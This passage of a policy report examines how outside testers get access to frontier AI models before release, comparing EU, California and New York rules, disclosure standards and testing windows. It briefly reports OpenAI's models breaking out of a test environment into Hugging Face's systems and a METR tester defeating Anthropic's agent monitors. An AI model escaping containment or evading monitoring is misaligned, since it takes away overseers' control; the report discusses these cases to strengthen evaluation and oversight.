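The public may never see any of this. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The developer has to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't require it to include the access terms.

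Even the AI Office may receive the access terms late. It can let a developer acting in good faith delay the full report by up to 15 business days, if the developer promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must explain why the developer went ahead with the release, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it doesn't have to describe the evaluators' access. The AI Office might therefore not know how long the evaluators had access until three weeks after the launch.

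Much therefore depends on how closely the AI Office reads these reports. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said the office needed many more staff and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. The office also has little experience enforcing these rules, since its powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

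### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to DLA Piper (2025), large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen says the revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year and that a system card can serve as the report.

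Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public disclosure duty with the EU's, under which developers disclose to regulators. But the legal summaries mention no duty to publish the dates of access, the checkpoint tested or the safeguards active at the time. On a plain reading, a developer might satisfy the clause on outside evaluators by naming them and stating which risks they tested.

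New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording about outside evaluators as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they justify the redactions and keep records.

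The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither state's final law includes this requirement. An audit might have given someone outside the company a reason to ask for the access records, even if the public never saw them.

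| Standard or law | Who follows it | What it covers | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers and testers, voluntarily | Version, safeguards, elicitation and time to interpret results, but no access dates | The public |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | SecureBio | Configurations, access window and likely effect of insufficient access | Readers of SecureBio's public reports |
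| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Outside evaluators' access and other resources | The AI Office, with no duty to publish the access terms |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public |

Of these, only the testers' voluntary standard, as SecureBio applies it, clearly commits anyone to publishing an access window.

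### How three reports from 2025 measured up

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were only ever partly met. No report met the other seven even partly, so a report that combined the best parts of all three would still have had large gaps.

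| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Two of the unmet criteria are especially important for negative results. No report gave full details of the elicitation, so readers could not judge whether better prompts or tools might have raised the scores. The reports also lacked specific conditions that would falsify their conclusions about capability, which lets a developer explain away a surprising score after seeing it.

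None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic had a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan. One example, with sensitive parts removed, would have made this clear.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. One comparison favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the original report showed that Gemini was improving but not that it was already performing at about the level of experts.

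The grading has limits. Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers had not ignored an existing standard. The grades also required judgement. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Other developers' reports would probably have scored lower, because Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available.

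### What has improved since

Reports from 2026 do better on several of these points, though this comparison is informal and not a new STREAM grading. OpenAI now uses the harder version of SecureBio's virology questions, gives some scores with refusals counted both ways, and said which of the GPT-5.6 Sol checkpoints SecureBio tested was the launch candidate.

OpenAI also now publishes numerical thresholds for its Critical biology tests, and it explained how it chose those for GPT-6 Astra. Even readers who disagree with the thresholds can see which scores would have led to a different verdict.

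Anthropic reported evidence against its verdict on Mythos 5.1, such as the disagreement among its three chemistry experts. STREAM has a criterion for notable disagreements like this one.

Disclosure of timing has not improved in the same way. OpenAI gave no dates for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra did include dates, so they can be disclosed even when the models tested are more capable.

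### Who controls the wording

Many findings reach the public only in the developer's system card, where the developer decides what to include. When testers publish separately, the developer usually reviews the draft. Some review is necessary because testers see confidential information, but readers need to know whether the developer could have removed a finding it disliked.

METR was unusually open about its terms of access in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It stated above the summary that OpenAI had to approve the text, then listed the access it had received.

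OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions, but METR could freely publish any that relied only on information that had since become public. METR reported no problematic changes and called the evaluation "an excellent step forward". This suggests OpenAI behaved well this time, but another developer with the same contract could behave differently.

SecureBio's stricter rule gives developers no authority to hide performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects the report's conclusions. It also discloses who funded the work and publishes corrections. SecureBio and the developer could make the rule easier to rely on by publishing their contract's clause on review.

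The European Commission's code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not mention control over publishing them. A separate provision on including evaluators' reports recognises that evaluators may keep control over publication, but it leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place.

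Evaluators who test a model after its release have clearer protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign the Code may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules. The developers' disclosure policies must normally allow publication within 30 business days. This rule would be harder to apply before a launch, because six weeks is longer than most known access windows and publishing early could reveal an unannounced product. But a developer could still promise testers that they can publish after the launch.

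### What government testers publish

In 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Readers could therefore see the institutes' own warnings, including that the o1 findings were preliminary.

Much less reaches the public in this form now. The American centre has stopped publishing its research. UK AISI still publishes research and tools for evaluators, such as its Engineering Playbook, but these do not replace a report on what it found in a particular model. Its work on monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning appeared in OpenAI's card.

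The international network of institutes has concentrated on shared methods. Its guidance of 24 July 2026, for outside evaluators and others who assess models, covers automated tests, which score each answer without direct human judgement (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). It doesn't cover a biologist's conversation with a model, and it doesn't make up for missing reports.

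Governments have good reasons to share some biology findings only with the developer. Their tests may draw on classified information, and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker before the developer fixes it. But those reasons do not apply to the dates of a test, the model version tested, or whether the filters were on, so an institute could publish these details even if it kept every result private.

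Private sharing could also support public reports. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. The institute could then confirm, for example, that a secret test measured what the developer claimed, without revealing the questions. The institute would have to be willing to sign a public statement.

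### Refusing to give a verdict

A tester can also disclose that it lacks evidence by declining to reach a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. If readers had been told only that Apollo tested the model, they might have taken that as approval.

With GPT-6 Astra, Apollo instead reported its results and warned that they were not substantial evidence. This is usually the better choice because readers get both the results and the warning. A complete refusal to report can keep preliminary findings, including worrying ones, from the public. Refusing makes more sense when the testers have so little data that any figure would mislead.

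A refusal informs readers only if someone publishes it. If the developer left it out of the system card and the tester's contract prevented a separate statement, readers could not tell a refusal from a test that never took place. Testers may also hesitate to refuse if they hope to be invited again. A public commitment such as SecureBio's makes it easier to object, because the tester can point to a rule that it applies to every developer.

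### What is safe to publish

Test questions about hazardous biology can themselves be dangerous, and publishing them also lets future models learn the answers. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and keeps one set of tasks entirely within the organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on the private tasks with their scores on the shared ones, which can reveal whether a model has seen the shared tasks in training.

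Disclosing access terms rarely carries such risks. A statement that a team had a model from 2 to 9 April, with filters off and ten runs for each question, would not help anyone make a weapon. Hazardous details include a prompt that got past a refusal, a known gap in a filter, or an answer that described a dangerous method. A report can state that the testers found a gap and told the developer, without describing the gap.

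Some access terms may be commercially sensitive. The dates could reveal when an unannounced product will launch, but this matters much less after the launch. A developer may also want to keep its exact quotas private, in which case the tester can report their effect, for example that they limited the tester to 20 attempts at each task.

More disclosure could also make a report seem more rigorous than it is. A report might list a dozen settings and still rest on a poor test, and busy readers may notice only the length of the list. An access statement should therefore be short and explain how the limits on access probably affected the result.

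### A model statement

The following statement describes an invented test of an invented model. It combines items from STREAM, *Audit Cards* and SecureBio's principles, and adds the working time.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model X, checkpoint B. The developer states that the released model has the same weights. The testers have not verified this. |
| Dates | Access from 1 to 12 March 2027 (10 weekdays), with checkpoint B available from 8 March (5 weekdays). The testers delivered their findings on 15 March, and the model launched on 18 March. |
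| Working time | Four biologists worked 50 hours in total, and two engineers worked 90. An outage cost one day. |
| Safeguards | Filters off, trained refusals on. The developer declined a request for a helpful-only version. The model refused 8% of written questions and 30% of runs with tools. |
| Interface and settings | Programmatic access at the highest reasoning setting, without web search or the raw chain of thought. The quota allowed 20 runs of each task with tools. |
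| Elicitation | The developer's recommended harness and two sets of prompts, with no further training. A repair on the last day raised the average score on tasks with tools by six points. |
| Tests | 300 written questions, ten times each; eight tasks with tools, 20 times each; and questioning by the biologists. No uplift trial. |
| Conclusion | The model outscored the average expert on the written questions. It completed six of the eight tasks with tools but never the other two. A single valid success on either of those would overturn the finding that it can't do them. The testers set this condition before they began. |
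| Effect of limited access | The finding on the two failed tasks is weak. Refusals interrupted some of the runs, and scores were still rising when access ended. Even 20 failures without refusals would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. |
| Payment and control | The developer paid the computing costs. It could remove confidential information but not findings. It removed one sentence, which did not affect the conclusion. |

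A system card could accurately describe the same test as "twelve days of independent testing" that found the model unable to complete two important tasks. But readers would not learn that the final checkpoint was tested for only five weekdays, or that the last repair had raised the scores.

This statement needs information from both sides, because the developer knows whether the checkpoint matches the released model, and the testers know how many hours they worked and what they had to leave out. If they disagree about an entry, the statement should include both versions and explain the difference. Such an explanation would have clarified whether METR's "three weeks" with o3 and OpenAI's "15 days" meant the same period.

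## Would longer windows make negative results more reliable?

More time makes a negative result more reliable when testers use it to repair faulty tests, repeat them and check the final version of the model. Extra time helps little when the model keeps refusing their questions, or when the test they need would take months to build. The usual benchmark for enough time is 20 business days, or four weeks, from the EU's code of practice.

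### The 20 business days in the EU code

Under the European Commission's code, a testing team should have time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The appropriate time depends on the risk and the method, including how new the method is. The code's example is that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and for most methods.

That is weaker than a rule. Charnock and colleagues describe the period first as one the code considers appropriate and, a few paragraphs later, as one it requires. A developer could give ten days to a team whose tests were ready and argue that this was appropriate, but ten days would be much harder to defend for a kind of test that nobody had run before.

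The 20 days also cover the whole evaluation, and the wording does not clearly promise access to the model every day. A team can write its tests before it gets access and analyse the results after access ends. A developer might therefore count two weeks of access, a week of preparation and a week of analysis as 20 business days.

The code lists other resources besides time. Where appropriate, teams should also get relevant information about the model and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should have enough computing power for repeat runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Twenty days of access with every filter on would probably not meet the code's standard.

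The code binds only developers that sign it. In a statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

A signatory may do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that counts as safe. It must have no reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk and must leave a wide margin for measurement error. It may also proceed without them if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then account for the uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also mentions 20 business days here, but as a possible length for a public call for evaluators, not for testing.

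*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the testers' own standard, AEF-1, as requiring enough time for a thorough assessment, adequate computing power and at least open-ended access to query the model. Neither that summary nor SecureBio's account of how it applies the standard gives a number of days.

Neither of the two biology capability tests with published dates lasted 20 business days. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, and 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra up to its final report. The safeguard test of the GPT-5.6 family lasted longer than 20 business days, but it did not measure the models' knowledge. SecureBio's undated tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may also have exceeded 20 business days.

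### Where extra days help

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers can use existing tools and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new methods, build software for a particular model or repeat failed runs. More time can also prevent false alarms, because testers can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before they report it.

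This argument assumes that staffing stays the same and that more days therefore mean more expert hours, which may not be true in practice. Excluding the two public holidays, SecureBio's three scientists would have had about 96 working hours between them during the GPT-5.5 window, and they spent about 22 of those questioning the model. They presumably had other work, but the length of the window was evidently not the only limit on their testing, and six scientists could have doubled the hours in the same week.

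The table applies the same reasoning to problems from earlier tests. The judgements in the second and third columns are estimates.

| Problem in a past test | Would more days have helped? | What else could have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals kept two scientists from assessing GPT-5.5 in their own fields | Hardly | A helpful-only version |
| SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.5 for only 22 hours | Only if they had spent the days on it | More scientists |
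| METR's access to o1-preview ended before it had resolved faults that looked fixable | Yes | More engineers, up to a point |
| OpenAI warned of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two days before METR's preliminary report | Yes | An earlier warning |
| An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a hazardous task, so OpenAI supplied a corrected one | Yes | An earlier test of refusals |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 did not measure whether it helps novices in a laboratory | Not with only 20 | Laboratory trials on a regular schedule |

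GPT-6.2 Astra is the best biology example of what testers can do with extra time. If SecureBio had been given only one week, it might have reported the fault in the model's refusals but not had time to check the fix.

Extra staff can make up for a shorter window only when the work can be done in parallel. Ten virologists can question a model at the same time, but ten engineers can't repair a harness ten times as fast, because they have to run the tests after each repair and read the results before choosing the next one.

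More staff or more time can't make up for access that hides what the model can do. Three more weeks of ordinary requests to GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate would probably have produced only more refusals of the DNA-screening task. If a developer will make only one improvement to access, it should usually be to provide a helpful-only version, because testers can use it from the first day.

Even four weeks would be too short to run a large laboratory trial or build a new benchmark. Under the EU code, testers should also be able to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it, and four weeks may be too short to match a team of specialists.

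### What a longer window costs

A developer can lengthen the window by starting earlier or launching later. If it starts earlier, the testers may spend most of their time on a checkpoint that is still in training. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. If the developer finishes the model before testing begins, the testers get the version that will be released, but the launch may slip by up to four weeks. A competitor that tests less could use that time to get ahead.

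Testers can avoid much of this trade-off by repairing their tests on an early checkpoint, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and spending the last week or so on the final one. A developer that sets aside that week in advance would need to delay the launch much less, if at all.

Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time, because someone has to supervise the access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest following common standards so that developers and testers spend less time negotiating terms. Much of the effort goes into setting up the access, so a four-week test should take less than four times as much staff time as a one-week test.

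Longer access also raises the risk of a leak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that remote testing may expose login credentials over the internet, and that stolen keys can stay valid for months. This matters particularly in biology because the helpful-only version is both the most useful to test and the most dangerous if access leaks. To limit this risk, a developer could give testers the ordinary version for four weeks and the helpful-only version for a few planned days.

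### Releasing the model in stages

A staged release gives a model to a small group of customers first, so outsiders can test the actual product while the developer can still change it easily. OpenAI had nine weekdays, counting the first day, to act on new findings between GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release on 26 June 2026 and its general release on 9 July.

When SecureBio ran BioTIER after the limited release, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts. It refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, letting through more than three times as many as the best systems do. The 99% answer rate suggests that OpenAI could have tightened the safeguards without seriously hindering legitimate biologists.

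SecureBio does not say whether it finished this test before 9 July. Its post describes Sol as released to a limited set of trusted organisations and does not mention a general release, which suggests that the test was finished before then. In that case, OpenAI could have strengthened the filters before the public got the model. But SecureBio reports no second run, so its post does not show whether the safeguards improved.

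This kind of release is better for checking safeguards than for ruling out a capability, unless the testers keep the access they had before the release. It also offers less protection if the first customers receive the model's weights.

The EU code also provides for testing after launch. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions, including those with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available. SecureBio could use such access to spend months on questions it could not settle in six weekdays. The model would already be in public use by the time SecureBio found any danger, although the developer of a closed model could still respond with stronger filters.

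### Reviews on a regular schedule

A launch date matters less if outsiders assess the whole company periodically. METR did something like this in a 2026 assessment of several developers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR tested internal state-of-the-art models, interviewed employees, and found that companies differ in how thoroughly they track their own compute use.

This kind of review can cover models that staff use long before customers do, and models the company never plans to release. It also suits slow biological work, such as the large laboratory trials that one organiser has proposed running every six months.

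With periodic reviews, a model that launches a week after one may go months without the same scrutiny, even if it is much more capable than its predecessor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where that isn't yet feasible, they recommend periodic reviews, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes. A large jump in biology scores could count as a material change.

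Illinois has gone further than California and New York on this point. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance with its requirements every year. One requirement is to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could check whether a company had done what it described, but that might not help much if the company had described only a short biology test.

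### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe two early cases, neither of which concerned biology.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have missed it even with more time.

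The other case followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site gave them a closer look, but they had little time and depended on what the company let them use.

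In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an arrangement that Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe as ongoing. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI partly kept its promise through its November agreements, none of which covers biology. Amodei said the purpose was to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices, which could in principle include biology testing.

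Biology is also missing from the three areas that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend covering first: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment. They argue that testing a final checkpoint before release typically requires only remote access, which is fair for a set of virology questions.

An embedded biology team could still gain a lot. It could start during training and have its tests working before the final checkpoint arrived, which would remove much of the conflict between a long window and an up-to-date model. It could use the helpful-only version on the company's own devices, which would lower the risk of a leak. It could ask staff which tools and settings work best, and what biological data the model was trained on.

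Few people can do this work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that evaluation groups may have to move staff away from pre-release testing to supply embedded teams. If SecureBio sent its virologists to one company for four months, other developers might get a shorter test or none.

An embedded team also works entirely on its host's systems, which limits its independence. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Those projects were very different from a biology test at OpenAI, but the dependence is similar, and remote testers of closed models face much of it too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving evaluators control of their own report, limiting what the developer can redact, and sending unresolved concerns to the company's board.

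### Government testing before release

Governments can bring classified knowledge and legal powers that private testers lack, but they have not necessarily had more time. UK AISI, which has listed chemical and biological misuse among its priorities because the potential harm is so large, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

President Trump's order of June 2026 and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would both allow longer windows. A full 30 days under either would include at least 20 weekdays, roughly matching the EU code's example, but only the bill would make a biological review compulsory.

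The European Commission may get deeper access instead. The AI Act mentions access through programmatic interfaces and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft on the Commission's access powers specifies model weights, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. The institute welcomed this as a way to find risks that tests through an interface can't, and to avoid long legal battles over what the Commission may demand.

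A right to see the weights is of little use without people who know what to look for. A government that can demand 30 days of access but has no virologists available may learn less than SecureBio did in six days. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code cited the British institute as a model for hiring because it has its own head-hunting team, pays unusually well for government work and recruits quickly. They feared that, without similar hiring practices, the EU's AI Office would lose technical experts to places like the British institute.

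### Levels of assurance for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading whole audits by how much confidence they justify. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, for time-limited audits, to AAL-4, for continuous verification meant to withstand deception. According to a summary by RockCyber, the paper recommends that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the leading developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

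These levels could help a reader tell an audit based on non-public information from one based on a company's own publications, but they would not settle how long a biology test should last. An AAL-1 audit is limited in time and might combine a good review of a company's safety procedures with only a few days of questioning the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes today's evaluators as dependent on company goodwill, and also recommends that their access and finances be secure whatever they find. A team with that security could more easily tell a developer that six days had not been enough and ask for the rest of the month.
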